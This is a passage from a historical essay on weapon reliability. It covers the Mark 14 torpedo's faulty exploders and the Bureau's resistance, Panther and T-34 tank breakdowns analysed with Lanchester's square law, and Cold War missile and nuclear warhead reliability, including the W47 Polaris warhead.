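With the magnetic trigger switched off, the torpedoes relied on the contact trigger alone, and crews began to hear them strike ships without exploding. The contact trigger's firing pin moved vertically, at right angles to the torpedo's path. When a torpedo hit a ship squarely, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides and could bend them, so that the pin struck the detonating cap too weakly or missed it. The trigger usually worked after a glancing hit, which was gentler, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

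The same mechanism worked well in an aircraft torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots, the forces on the pin were almost twice as large. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the torpedoes then became faster, and nobody repeated the test at the new speed.

On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa*, under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, found one of Japan's largest tankers sailing toward it. The Submarine Force Museum follows the attack through Daspit's patrol report. Two early hits exploded and stopped the tanker. Daspit then fired nine more torpedoes, one at a time, at a ship that could not move. All nine hit, and none exploded. One bounced off the hull and leapt out of the water, and Daspit wrote, "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this." He kept his last torpedo for examination and went back to Pearl Harbor.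 (Matthews's version, again from the documentary, adds up to 18 torpedoes fired, where the patrol report has 15.)

Nine duds out of nine is strong evidence despite the small sample. If fewer than 72% of such shots failed on average, a run like this would happen about 5% of the time at most. Bad aim could not explain the result, since the hits were plain to see and hear. Yet a report to the Bureau that summer had listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes and over 600 hits. At that rate, about 1.5% of hits, nine duds in a row would be practically impossible.

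Lockwood's staff fired three torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii. Two exploded, and a diver helped recover the third, which the staff took apart to find the damage. They also dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates set at different angles. Until a repair was ready, captains tried to hit ships at an angle, which reduced the number of duds. The workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing pins from an aluminium alloy. The Bureau, which had found the same fault by firing at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay, preferred a stronger spring. The navy adopted both, and by October 1943 the Mark 14 was a dependable weapon.

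The Mark 14 still sometimes circled back toward the submarine that fired it, and Cox writes that the navy never completely fixed this. No American submarine is known to have been sunk by its own Mark 14, but a newer torpedo, the electric Mark 18, circled back and sank the *Tang* in October 1944. Such failures were probably too rare to show up in a few test shots.

### Why the Bureau blamed the crews

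The Bureau had good reasons to doubt the captains. Some captains hit with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others in the same waters with the same equipment hit with less than 10%, which suggests that aim and judgement mattered a great deal. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to estimate a target's course or see what a torpedo had done. The official figures also made the torpedo look good, because they counted many premature explosions as hits and many duds as misses.

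But the Bureau was also used to not being contradicted. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* explains that the navy's bureaus were half-independent and even King had no direct authority over them. Officers were reluctant to challenge the Bureau on its own subject, and the admiral in charge of the submarines at Pearl Harbor in 1942 took its side. Some captains lost their commands for poor results. Cox thinks some of them deserved it, but a captain who saw this happen had less reason to report a run of misses honestly.

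The Bureau's denial does not seem to have been inevitable, although *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study from Montana State University, argues that it was, based on theories of how experts build and defend their knowledge. Milford points out that the same Bureau brought in three outside companies to help design its gunnery computers, a similarly secret project from about the same time. Blandy himself ordered the depth tests of early 1942. After more than a year and a half of war, he also told Newport that much of its current work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

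Lockwood ran his own tests partly because he had the means. They required a fishing net, a cliff, some steel plates and a few torpedoes, and he already had the torpedoes. He also had no design to defend, and his crews were risking their lives with these weapons. The tests' low cost weakens the excuse that Newport lacked the money to find the faults in peacetime. Live shots at ships were expensive, but as Matthews notes, Newport could have dropped a dummy warhead from a crane.

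### The case for the Bureau

Milford thinks the submariners exaggerated their part in the repairs. The Bureau acted quickly on the contact exploder once someone had identified the fault. Because each fault masked the next, even a perfectly open-minded Bureau would have needed several rounds of testing.

*A New Perspective*, published in *The Submarine Review*, goes further, arguing that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling and that secrecy kept later historians from seeing what it had achieved. Its author, whose father had worked on navy exploders, used documents that were classified until 1996. These describe later versions of the Mark 6 with an electric detonator in place of the firing pin, and two new magnetic exploders, the Mark 9 and Mark 10.

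The documents show that the Bureau and its outside scientists built better exploders. They are much weaker evidence that submarines used the magnetic ones in combat, because the manuals explain how to operate the devices or make them safe but do not record attacks. They also date from October 1944 and later, a year after the repairs that mattered. The author found no reports of Mark 18 torpedoes fired in combat either, although Rowland and Boyd write that these torpedoes made up at least 65% of those submarines fired in the last six months of the war.

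The article also compares the 1926 result, one success in two shots, with the standard set for the proximity fuze, a radio device that set off a shell near an aircraft. The Bureau required that fuze to succeed only half the time before production could start. But the fuze then went through trials at fourteen proving grounds, while Newport ran no comparable trials of the Mark 6. Even this article calls the first two years of the war the torpedo's real test period, and "a colossal failure".

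### What the faults cost

Wartime claims are a poor guide to how many ships the submarines sank. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, Lockwood claimed about 4,000 vessels and 10 million tons. He blamed most of the gap between this and the post-war count on defective torpedoes. The official count, *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, credits American submarines with 1,314 vessels and 5.3 million tons, about half of all the tonnage Japan lost. (Matthews gives them 55% of all Japanese vessels lost, but that is their share of merchant tonnage. Their share of vessels was 43%.)

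Sources differ on how much shipping American submarines sank in 1942. Defense Media Network says they fired 1,442 torpedoes that year and gives the post-war count of ships sunk as 109, totaling 41,871 tons. That would make the average ship smaller than 400 tons, so the tonnage must be wrong. The National Park Service's *War in the Pacific* gives 180 ships and 725,000 tons, which is much more plausible.

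The totals do not show that each torpedo sank more ships after the repairs. In 1942 the submarines used 8 torpedoes for each ship they sank if the count of 180 sinkings is right, and 13 if the count of 109 is right. They fired 14,748 over the whole war, which leaves about 13,300 for the later years, or 11 to 12 per ship on either count. If 180 is right, the submarines sank fewer ships per torpedo after 1942 than in that year, although the contact exploder was still faulty for nine months of the later period.

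The repairs almost certainly helped, because the tests showed what was wrong and the new parts fixed it. But this ratio also depends on how freely captains fired. In 1942 torpedoes were scarce, and captains had orders to rely on the magnetic exploder so that one torpedo might be enough for each target. Once production caught up, captains could fire several at once. The Mark 18 was also slower than the Mark 14. According to NavWeaps, the older steam torpedoes had a 17% better hit rate against merchant ships.

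Total sinkings rose from 725,000 tons in 1942 to 1.5 million in 1943. But the submarines had a working contact exploder only for the last few months of 1943, so much of the rise must have come from earlier repairs or other causes. The navy had more and larger submarines and began to send them out in groups. Bolder captains replaced some of the cautious ones. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that codebreaking was giving submarines more chances to attack even while the torpedoes were faulty. Unrestricted's *December 1941*, an online history of the campaign, also attributes the slow start to competing priorities and long voyages from base.

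Good torpedoes might have let American submarines do their damage about six months sooner. This estimate assumes that they would have doubled the sinkings of 1942, adding 725,000 tons, which is about six months of sinkings at the 1943 rate. The doubling is a guess, but a plausible one, since U-boats would probably have scored a third to two-thirds more hits without the faults in German torpedoes. Early losses would also have hurt Japan more than the same losses later, because a ship sunk in 1942 could carry no cargo in 1943 or 1944. But Japan would probably have protected its shipping sooner.

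The faults clearly decided some engagements. With working torpedoes, *Tinosa* would have sunk its tanker, and *Tunny* might well have sunk or crippled a carrier. The faults may also have mattered in the Philippines in December 1941, where, according to the documentary, submarines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. *Damn the torpedoes* argues that working torpedoes could at least have slowed the Japanese landings. That is plausible, but the crews were also new to war. The faults probably delayed the campaign against Japanese shipping by some months, but the United States still won the war.

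Japan, meanwhile, had excellent torpedoes. Its navy expected to be outnumbered by the Americans, and according to Cox it spent more than a decade developing the Type 93, a long-range torpedo for surface ships, and tested it extensively with live shots at real targets. The Type 93 sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers. It was reliable but not very safe, because it carried compressed oxygen. At the battle of Midway, the cruiser *Mikuma* suffered fatal damage when its own torpedoes exploded. Japan, the weaker side, lost the war even though it had tested its torpedoes more carefully than the United States had.

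### Three navies compared

The German and American navies each trusted their magnetic exploder after two live shots. In both navies, the testing station knew about part of the depth error before the submarines went to war and did not warn their crews. The pressure to fix the torpedoes came mainly from officers whose crews were firing them.

Germany still dealt with its worst faults about a year faster. Dönitz commanded all the U-boats, and the failures off Norway were so conspicuous that Raeder appointed a commission within two weeks. American submarines in the Pacific had several commanders, who disagreed about the torpedoes. The British only had to switch to their contact exploder.

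In the table, times run from each navy's entry into the war, except that the British times run from the attack on *Sheffield*.

| Navy and fault | Time to admit it | Time to repair it | Who forced the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: deep running | 7 weeks | 29 months to find the last cause | Kattentidt and Dönitz, later the crew of U-94 |
| Germany: magnetic exploder | 2 weeks | Abandoned after 9 months; no dependable version for over 3 years | Dönitz |
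| Germany: contact exploder | 8 months | 9 to 12 months | Dönitz and Raeder's commission |
| Britain: magnetic exploder | Hours | Hours, by changing to contact exploders | Somerville's force, after its own failed attack |
| United States: deep running | 4 months for four feet, 8 months for ten | 8 months, by setting torpedoes shallower | Lockwood and King |
| United States: magnetic exploder | About 9 months, though the Bureau disputed how often it failed | Switched off after 18 months | Lockwood and Nimitz |
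| United States: contact exploder | About 21 months | About 22 months | Daspit and Lockwood |

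## Tank breakdowns and numbers in the field, 1941–1945

Crews know at once when their tank breaks down, so armies quickly found out which of their tanks were unreliable, while navies had needed years to understand their torpedoes. Tank breakdowns mostly lowered availability, the share of the force fit to fight on a given day, whereas a faulty torpedo wasted a shot.

The best-known case is the Panther, which Germany developed after its army met the Soviet T-34 in 1941. The Panther weighed about 45 tonnes, while the T-34 and the American Sherman weighed a little over 30. The Panther's long 75 mm gun was more powerful than their standard guns, and its sloped front armour was equivalent to about 140 mm of upright plate, compared with about 90 mm for theirs.

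### How far each tank could drive

The Panther's weakest part was its final drive, the last set of gears between the engine and each track. These gears turn slowly and with great force, so they carry heavier loads than the rest of the transmission. After the war the French army repaired abandoned Panthers and ran some until 1949. Singer, in *The Chieftain's Hatch*, quotes the army's 1947 report, which found that final drives lasted 150 km on average and engines 1,000 km. The designers had intended the mechanical parts to last 5,000 km. Half of the Panthers abandoned in Normandy in 1944 had broken final drives. The report calls the Panther "in no way a strategic tank" and notes that the Germans moved it by rail even for journeys of 25 km.

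The French figure of 150 km is probably too low for a Panther in good condition, since the French were driving salvaged ones. Tank and AFV News' *From the Editor* (2015), a collection of extracts from books about the Panther, includes a German battalion's report from the spring of 1944. The battalion had replaced 13 final drives in 30 Panthers since the start of March. At one failure every 150 km, those tanks would have driven only about 65 km each in six weeks, which seems too little for a unit in combat. The report still lists final drives as a very common cause of breakdowns.

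Accounts differ on why the part was so weak. The historian Thomas Jentz blames a drive train meant for a 30-tonne vehicle. Walther Spielberger writes that a better design worked flawlessly in tests, using planetary gears to spread the load over more teeth, but that Germany lacked the machines to mass-produce it. British engineers found that some gears were badly hardened, but a collector who restored a Panther found its gears as strong as modern ones.

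The early T-34 was not durable either. The Soviet Union sent one to the Aberdeen proving ground in the United States, and according to Lost History it broke down beyond repair after 343 km because a poor air filter had let dirt into the engine. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Americans rated it below their own tanks for mechanical reliability. This was a single tank, and Tank Archives, a site that translates Soviet documents, warns in *Aberdeen* (2013) that the summary of the tests is misleading out of context. Early T-34s also had a four-speed gearbox that drivers struggled to shift, and by 1943 the factories were replacing it with a five-speed one.

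Later T-34s lasted much longer. The Soviet 6th Guards Tank Army found that they ran for 2,000 to 2,500 km, or 250 to 300 hours, according to a translation by Tank Archives (2013). The army received its Guards title only in September 1944, so the figures describe the tank near the end of the war.

In the same Soviet figures, the M4A2, a diesel version of the Sherman, had the same life as the T-34. These figures are some of the better evidence on the Sherman's reliability. General Dwight Eisenhower wrote in March 1945 of its "great reliability", but Singer's editor recalls Jentz insisting that no document proves the tank was so reliable. The Sherman Tank Site describes the US Army's long effort to extend the life of another version's engine, which suggests the army was not satisfied with that engine.

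### The Panther at Kursk, July 1943

In July 1943 Germany attacked a bulge in the Soviet front around the city of Kursk. It sent 200 Panther tanks, all in one regiment, into their first battle. The regiment reached its assembly area on 3 July, according to Weapons and Warfare, and attacked on the 5th. Mike's Research's *Panthers at Kursk 1943* (2019), a hobbyist's detailed history, adds that the crews had trained only in platoons of five and that radio silence kept them from checking their radios.

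The table's figures for 4 July and the evening of 6 July come from the Dupuy Institute's *Appendix II* (2021), and its other daily counts come from that history.

| July 1943 | Panthers fit for action | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | March to the front; at least two broke down |
| 5, morning | 184 | Mud and mines stopped many at a ravine |
| 6, morning | 166 | Minefield, artillery and dug-in Soviet tanks |
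| 6, evening | 40 | |
| 7, evening | 20 | Six had been lost to engine fires before the day's attack |
| 10, evening | 10 | |
| 11, evening | 38 | Workshops returned repaired tanks |
| 14, morning | 36 | New attack |
| 14, evening | 20 | Six destroyed |
| 21 | 41 | 85 others needed repair, 16 were going back to Germany, 58 were destroyed |

The count for the morning of 6 July is suspicious. It equals 184 minus the 18 Panthers reported lost the day before, so someone may have calculated it without including breakdowns. Many of the tanks missing that evening may have stopped on the first day.

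German records often don't separate damaged, destroyed and broken-down tanks, as the Dupuy Institute's *III Panzer Corps Tank Loss Reports 9-21 July 1943* (2018) points out. For the Panthers there are two reports on 10 July, and they conflict. The quartermaster listed 76 losses, of which 54, or 71%, were mechanical. The regiment's own report accounts for all 200 tanks:

- 10 were still facing the enemy.
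- 25 were total losses, 23 from enemy hits and 2 from fires on the march.
- 100 were in workshops, 56 with damage from guns or mines and 44 with technical faults.
- 65 were back from repair or nearly so, with no cause recorded.

Of the 190 tanks out of action, the cause is known for 125, and 46 of those (37%) had broken down. The cause is unknown for the other 65, so breakdowns could account for between 24% and 58% of the total. Minor faults take less time to repair than shell damage, so the 65 probably included many breakdowns, and the true share is probably in the upper half of that range. The Dupuy Institute thinks the quartermaster's report was incomplete, so the report's figure of 71% is probably too high.

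The Panthers made up 184 of the 268 tanks in the attack they joined on 5 July, so breakdowns must have greatly weakened that attack. But they were only about 7% of the 2,700 German tanks that *Mine and Countermine Operations in the Battle of Kursk* counts in the whole battle. Waiting for the Panthers may have done more harm than their breakdowns. Germany postponed the offensive from 15 May to 5 July, partly because Hitler insisted on having them, and the Soviets used those seven weeks to lay mines and dig in.

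### What Germany repaired

At the end of July 1943 only 16% of Panthers were fit for action. According to Steven Zaloga, another of the historians in the Tank and AFV News collection, this rose to 37% by December and 78% by the end of May 1944. Engineers had fixed the blown gaskets in September. In November they began limiting the engine's speed, which cut its power from 700 to about 580 horsepower and the tank's top speed from 55 to 45 km/h. Germany gave up some capability to get a tank that broke down less. (Not every change helped. More than 700 engines from that autumn had bearings that often failed.)

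The final drive remained a problem until the end of the war. In January 1945 a German tank commission heard reports of 370 defective final drives in Panthers, and of troops abandoning tanks because of this fault alone. Engineers had been discussing planetary gears for a year and a half without result, and even a special bonus had not produced a better design.

Three of the conditions under which competition rewards assurance clearly held here: everyone saw the failures, knew which part had failed, and suffered for it in battle. But while an engine governor was cheap, new final drives needed scarce machine tools, and Germany also wanted as many tanks as possible each month.

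### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of battle during the First World War that shows why availability matters so much. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it as follows. Two sides have $A$ and $B$ tanks. Each tank on the first side destroys $a$ enemy tanks per hour, and each tank on the second destroys $b$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

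As the battle goes on, both numbers fall, but $aA^2 - bB^2$ does not change, because its rate of change is $2aA(-bB) - 2bB(-aA) = 0$. If it is positive at the start, $A$ can never reach zero, so the first side wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its tanks times the square of their number. The number is squared because an extra tank adds to its own side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over one more target.

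Suppose one army has 100 tanks at 40% availability and another has 60 at 80%. The first can field 40 tanks and the second 48. To match the second army, the first needs tanks that are $(48/40)^2 = 1.44$ times as good. If the tanks are equally good, the second army destroys all 40 and has $\sqrt{48^2 - 40^2} \approx 27$ left. If every tank on both sides had been working, the first army could have won with tanks only a little over a third as good as the enemy's.

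By the evening of 6 July, the Panther regiment had a fifth of its tanks left, so by this measure it had lost 96% of its strength. Repaired tanks return a few at a time, so they add less strength than the same number returning together. MacKay shows that an army that fights in $N$ equal groups, one after another, has only $1/N$ of the strength it would have if it fought all at once. So 120 tanks that fight in three successive groups of 40 are worth about 69 that fight together.

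The model assumes that every tank can aim at any enemy tank, that quality stays constant, and that neither side retreats or uses the terrain. In real battles, many tanks can't see the enemy. If gunners fire blindly into an area, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. MacKay shows that the same can happen when a few superior weapons face many weaker ones that cannot all aim at them. This fairly describes some Panther battles.

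The historical evidence for the square law is mixed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a study in which the law explained 99% of the variation in American troop numbers on Iwo Jima. But a linear law explained 90% of it, so a good fit doesn't prove much. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) reviews attempts to fit the laws to Kursk, including one in which none of the classical versions fitted consistently. MacKay cites an analysis of many battles, which implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7. In the example, the first army's tanks would then need to be 1.14 times as good, compared with 1.2 times under the linear law and 1.44 under the square law. The side with fewer working tanks needs better ones in every version, but how much better is quite uncertain.

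### Enough reliability for the expected life

Durable parts cost money, machine time and good steel, so they also cost tanks. A common argument holds that Soviet planners accepted short-lived parts because tanks seldom survived long enough to wear them out. If so, competition rewards enough reliability for a weapon's expected life, and anything beyond that is wasted. (Makers of cheap expendable drones now reason in much the same way.)

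The logic is easy to check. Suppose the enemy destroys a tank after $D$ km on average, breakdowns stop it after $L$ km on average, and both risks are constant. The chance that a breakdown comes first is

$$\frac{D}{D+L}$$

If the enemy destroys a tank after 500 km on average, then a tank that breaks down every 150 km has a 77% chance of breaking down first. The chance falls to 18% for a tank that breaks down every 2,250 km, the middle of the range for late T-34s. Extending that distance to 5,000 km only lowers the chance to 9%, so most of the benefit comes from getting rid of the very weak parts.

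The evidence that Soviet planners made this choice deliberately is thin. Tank Archives (2019) objects that the T-34's designers tested it for reliability from the start. They drove one prototype for 3,000 km, and drove it another 1,230 km with extra weight to see how thicker armour would affect it. The early engine had a warranty of 150 hours, and Soviet testers asked for at least 250, still a modest request, in a report that Tank Archives (2019) also translated.

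The field evidence fits the argument better. Tank Archives' *Reliability and Repairs in the 2nd Tank Army* (2017) gives figures for one Soviet army that attacked during the battle of Kursk. On 16 July it had 238 working T-34s, and 167 of them had only 50 to 100 engine hours left. By the end of the month, the enemy had knocked out 235, 61 of them beyond repair, and breakdowns had stopped 71. Soviet reports could count the same tank several times (Tank Archives, 2014). Breakdowns caused about 23% of the stoppages, so longer-lived engines would have helped, but much less than protection from German guns.

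The Panthers broke down at least twice as often per day as these T-34s, even if none of the 65 tanks with no recorded cause had broken down. Designing most of the Panther's parts to last 5,000 km was of little use, because the final drive failed long before that. The T-34's parts seem to have worn out at more similar times. According to Tank Archives (2020), its suspension springs needed replacing every 300 to 350 hours, only slightly longer than the late-war engine lasted.

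### Breakdowns and the war in the east

Breakdowns sped up Germany's defeat in the east and added to its losses, but they were probably a minor cause compared with output, manpower and fuel. Robert Forczyk, also in the Tank and AFV News collection, gives them more weight, arguing that the T-34's mobility and reliability contributed greatly to the Soviet victory in Ukraine in 1943. Panther units could not drive even 100 km without significant losses, and the first version could not turn while reversing, which it often had to do in retreat. A retreating army also has to leave behind many broken tanks that an advancing army could collect, and towing one Panther took three heavy half-tracks.

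But there were never enough Panthers for this to decide the war. If 78% of the regiment's 200 Panthers had been fit at the end of July 1943, instead of 16%, Germany would have had 124 more fit tanks. The two sides used about 13,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in the 50 days of fighting around Kursk, according to Aspects of History's *Ben Wheatley on The Panzers of Prokhorovka*, an interview with a historian of the battle. Wheatley says the Red Army won despite losing at least 6,064 tanks. He also thinks Germany had lost the eastern war long before that summer. According to The Past's *The Panzers of Prokhorovka*, a review of his book, the SS tank formations ended the Kursk fighting with more tanks than they had at the start.

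Over the war, Germany built about 6,000 Panthers and the Soviet Union built more than 50,000 T-34s. In 1944 and 1945, about two in three Panthers were fit for use on a typical day. Keeping all of them fit would have given Germany about as many extra usable tanks as building another 3,000 with two in three fit, and it would still have needed crews and fuel for them.

Some of the breakdowns resulted from these shortages. Lack of fuel reduced driver training, and poorly trained drivers broke final drives. Jentz thinks experienced drivers who stopped for maintenance could keep a Panther in satisfactory condition. Under Allied bombing, spare parts fell from at least a quarter of German tank production in 1943 to 8% in late 1944, so workshops had to take parts from other tanks.

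## Ballistic missiles and nuclear warheads, 1950–1987

Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile in war, so countries that have them must estimate their reliability from a small number of test flights and, for the warheads, even fewer nuclear explosions. During the Cold War, American estimates of missile reliability were modest, but the estimates for at least two warheads were far too optimistic.

### Reliability becomes a profession

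The reliability problems began with electronics. During and after the Second World War, armed forces filled their ships and aircraft with radar and radio sets that ran on vacuum tubes, which burn out like light bulbs. According to a figure often repeated in reliability textbooks, the US Navy's electronic equipment worked only about 30% of the time during exercises. Crews noticed the failures because they used the equipment every day, and the services had good reason to pay for more reliable equipment because they were already paying for spare tubes and repairmen.

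In 1952 the Department of Defense and the electronics industry set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). Its 1957 report recommended that contracts state the required reliability as a number, and that manufacturers demonstrate it by testing samples under heat, cold and vibration. A radio could then fail its acceptance test for poor reliability as well as poor range. These ideas became military standards, and contractors hired specialists to meet them. By February 1960, when Anderson of the Strategic Air Command spoke to the missile makers, the military and industry were holding their sixth joint symposium on missile reliability.

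Missiles were harder to test than radios because each one flies only once. Robert Lusser, a German engineer who had worked on the V-1 and later on missiles for the US Army, wanted manufacturers to concentrate on individual parts. If a missile needs all of its 1,000 parts, each must work 99.99% of the time for the missile to work 90% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that a single part is this reliable by counting failures would take about 30,000 tests with no failures.

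Lusser's alternative was to test a smaller sample of parts until they broke, measure how much their strength varied, and leave a wide margin above the heaviest load. Suppose brackets break at 10 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, and never have to carry more than 5. If their strengths follow a bell curve, only about one bracket in 3.5 million will be too weak. (Real strengths may not follow the curve that far from the average, and a margin is no help against a load that nobody expected.)

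### Early flights and a public quarrel

The first two Atlas missiles, in 1957, failed soon after launch. The Titan began better, with four successes in a row in 1959, but the next two missiles exploded at or near the launch pad. After four successes in four flights, the failure rate could still have been as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). The first solid-fuelled Minuteman flew almost perfectly in February 1961, but another exploded that August in the first launch from a silo.

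These were development flights, but the Strategic Air Command cared about operational reliability, which is broader. Anderson defined it as the probability that, once the order arrived and the crew pressed the button, the missile would launch and its warhead would explode at full power close enough to the target. It therefore depended on the silo doors, cables, fuel-loading equipment and crew as well as the missile. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes the current American definition, which is similar and excludes only enemy action. Anderson wanted some tests without notice, to put crews under something like the pressure of war, but in 1960 the command lacked permission to fire missiles from their operational sites.

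In January 1964 Senator Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate and Air Force Reserve general, said that the country's long-range missiles were not dependable. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, answered that no information, classified or otherwise, supported this, and accused Goldwater of damaging national security. Both had a stake in the argument because Goldwater wanted more bombers and McNamara was relying on missiles to replace them.

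### What the war plan assumed

The secret figures partly supported each man. A Strategic Air Command briefing for President Lyndon Johnson on 29 September 1964 led the deputy secretary of defense to ask how reliable the Minuteman was. Wheeler (1964), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered two days later in *MINUTEMAN Missile Reliability*, a top-secret memo with a short analysis attached.

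American nuclear war planners assumed a low reliability for every new type of missile until tests justified a higher one. The table's last column shows what each assumption meant for a planner who wanted at least a 93% chance that one missile would work.

| Stage | Assumed reliability | Missiles needed per target |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles go on alert | 0.2 | 12 |
| Ready to start operational tests | 0.4 | 6 |
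| Within 90 days of finishing the tests, if the results support it | 0.6 | 3 |

By October 1964 the Air Force had tried to launch 26 Minuteman A missiles, the first version. Of these, 22 left the ground and 16 of those flew successfully:

$$\frac{22}{26} \times \frac{16}{22} \approx 0.85 \times 0.73 \approx 0.62$$

(The analysis gives 0.61, apparently because of rounding down.) For the newer Minuteman B, 23 attempts had produced 21 launches and 15 successful flights, a success rate of 0.65. The war plan still used 0.4 for it because its tests were not due to finish until May 1965.

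At 95% confidence, 16 successes in 26 attempts are consistent with a true reliability anywhere from 41% to 80%. If three missiles are aimed at one target, the chance that at least one works is 79% at the bottom of that range, 94% at a reliability of 60%, and more than 99% at the top.

The Joint Chiefs had approved 25 test launches for the Minuteman A and 50 for the Minuteman B because the second force was larger. The size of a force has little effect on how precisely tests can estimate its reliability, and doubling the number of launches reduces the margin of error by only about 30%. But the extra launches were worthwhile, since an error in the Minuteman B estimate would have affected more of the war plan.

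This system of assumed values is better described as cautious than as accurate, the 
word Wheeler's staff used. The Minuteman A matched its assumed reliability of 0.6 partly because planners could use that figure only if test results supported it, and the Minuteman B was doing much better than its 0.4. The system also gave the Air Force a strong reason to test. Raising a missile's assumed reliability from 0.4 to 0.6 halved the number needed per target, so a successful series of tests could be worth as much as doubling the force.

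For the tests, crews had to remove the nuclear warhead and ship missiles from their bases to a test range in California. The 0.62 therefore did not cover the warhead, although the Strategic Air Command's own definition of reliability did. The whole weapon must have been less reliable than that figure suggests.

Goldwater was right that nobody could depend on a single Minuteman, but McNamara had bought hundreds of them, so he was right that the force could do its job. Using extra missiles to make up for unreliable ones became expensive when the targets were hard to destroy. In one of Anderson's examples, a warhead that exploded as designed had a less than even chance of destroying its protected target. A cautious planner then needed 9 missiles per target if tests had shown a reliability of 80%, and 25 if they had shown 40%. No number of extra missiles could make up for a design fault that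 stopped every warhead of the type from working.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always explode when the president orders it and never explode otherwise. Weapon designers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because every lock that prevents an unwanted explosion is one more part that must open when the president gives the order.

The Department of Defense ranked its demands on warhead designers. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, give the order:

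1. nuclear safety
2. size and weight
3. safety against scattering plutonium
4. reliability
5. yield (the power of the explosion)
6. economical use of nuclear materials
7. simplicity of operation

Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion therefore came first. Size and weight came second, and reliability ranked below them but above yield. Because size and weight largely determine how far a missile can carry its warheads, this order put one kind of capability ahead of reliability, at least on paper.

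Three physicists who reviewed the arsenal for Congress, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, describe how a modern warhead is meant to achieve "never". A barrier surrounds the electrical parts that set off the explosion, and power can get in only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives the operator's code, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. Tests and analysis put the chance that an accident closes any one of them at less than one in a thousand. If the two are independent, the chance that both close is less than

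$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is the official requirement. The designers also included weak links, parts such as capacitors that a fire would destroy before it could defeat the strong links, leaving the warhead dead.

The calculation is the same as for aiming several missiles at one target, and it has the same weakness, since one crash might damage both switches. Drell and colleagues accept that nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million for every possible accident. Adding the strong links can reduce reliability only slightly. If each failed to close on command once in a thousand times, about 0.2% of warheads would be duds.

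The official ranking did not always determine what officials chose. A newer explosive can survive an impact at more than 1,200 miles per hour, whereas the ordinary kind may detonate at 100. But the newer one has only two-thirds as much energy for its weight. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive for the W88, a warhead for the submarine-launched Trident II missile. Using the newer one would have meant giving up about 10% of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some yield. Officials judged the safety benefit insignificant on a submarine. The 1990 panel was less sure, partly because the warheads sit around a rocket motor that can detonate.

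From 1974, people repeatedly warned that a fire on a parked bomber carrying the SRAM-A, an air-launched missile, could make the missile's warhead scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept these missiles on alert bombers until June 1990, by which time the concern had become public.

### The Polaris warhead

The W47 was the warhead of Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines. The Livermore laboratory in California designed it in the late 1950s and had to make it very small. In a 1958 test, engineers set off its ordinary explosive at a single point, as an accident might, and got a nuclear explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT. The United States later adopted a safety standard that limited the nuclear yield from such an accident to the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

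The United States and the Soviet Union then stopped nuclear testing from late 1958 to 1961, so Livermore couldn't test a safer design. Instead, it added a mechanical safety device, a wire of neutron-absorbing metal folded inside the bomb's hollow core to prevent a chain reaction. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead armed itself. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and according to Miller and colleagues, the designers were fully confident in this one.

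The wire tended to become brittle in storage and could break or get stuck. A warhead with the wire still inside was a dud. The laboratory inspected a sample of warheads and found that the mechanism in many of them would not finish arming, and that the number of such failures was growing as the warheads aged.

A large share of the W47 warheads would have failed, possibly more than half. Many accounts say 75%, but that seems to be the top of a range of estimates that starts at 50%. Miller and colleagues, who worked at the laboratory that built the W47, are the most reliable source, and they write only that "a large fraction" would have been duds. Their figure of three-quarters is for the share of all troubled designs whose problems were found through nuclear tests.

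Even the lower estimate would have upset a war plan. Suppose a missile that works 60% of the time carries a warhead that works 50% of the time. Three of them would give a 66% chance of at least one explosion, where a planner who trusted the warhead would expect 94%. If 75% of the warheads were duds, the chance would be 39%. (The 60% is borrowed from Minuteman, so this shows the size of the effect and is not an estimate for Polaris.)

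In a full test on 6 May 1962, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile over the Pacific, and its live warhead exploded at full power. But one success in one attempt shows only, at 95% confidence, that reliability is above 5%, so the test was hardly more informative than the two test shots of the Mark 14's exploder. Technicians had also modified the warhead beforehand, so it may not have resembled those at sea. Livermore eventually solved the problem by replacing the W47's primary, the small fission bomb that sets off the rest, with one that was safe without the wire.

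The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, had a similar history at the rival laboratory, Los Alamos. In 1959 two accidents with the type of explosive it used killed six people. Los Alamos switched to a safer explosive while nuclear testing was suspended, so it relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident in the new version that they did not test it as soon as testing resumed, and the W52 entered service in April 1962. When they later tested it, the yield was too low for military use. A new design passed its test within three months.

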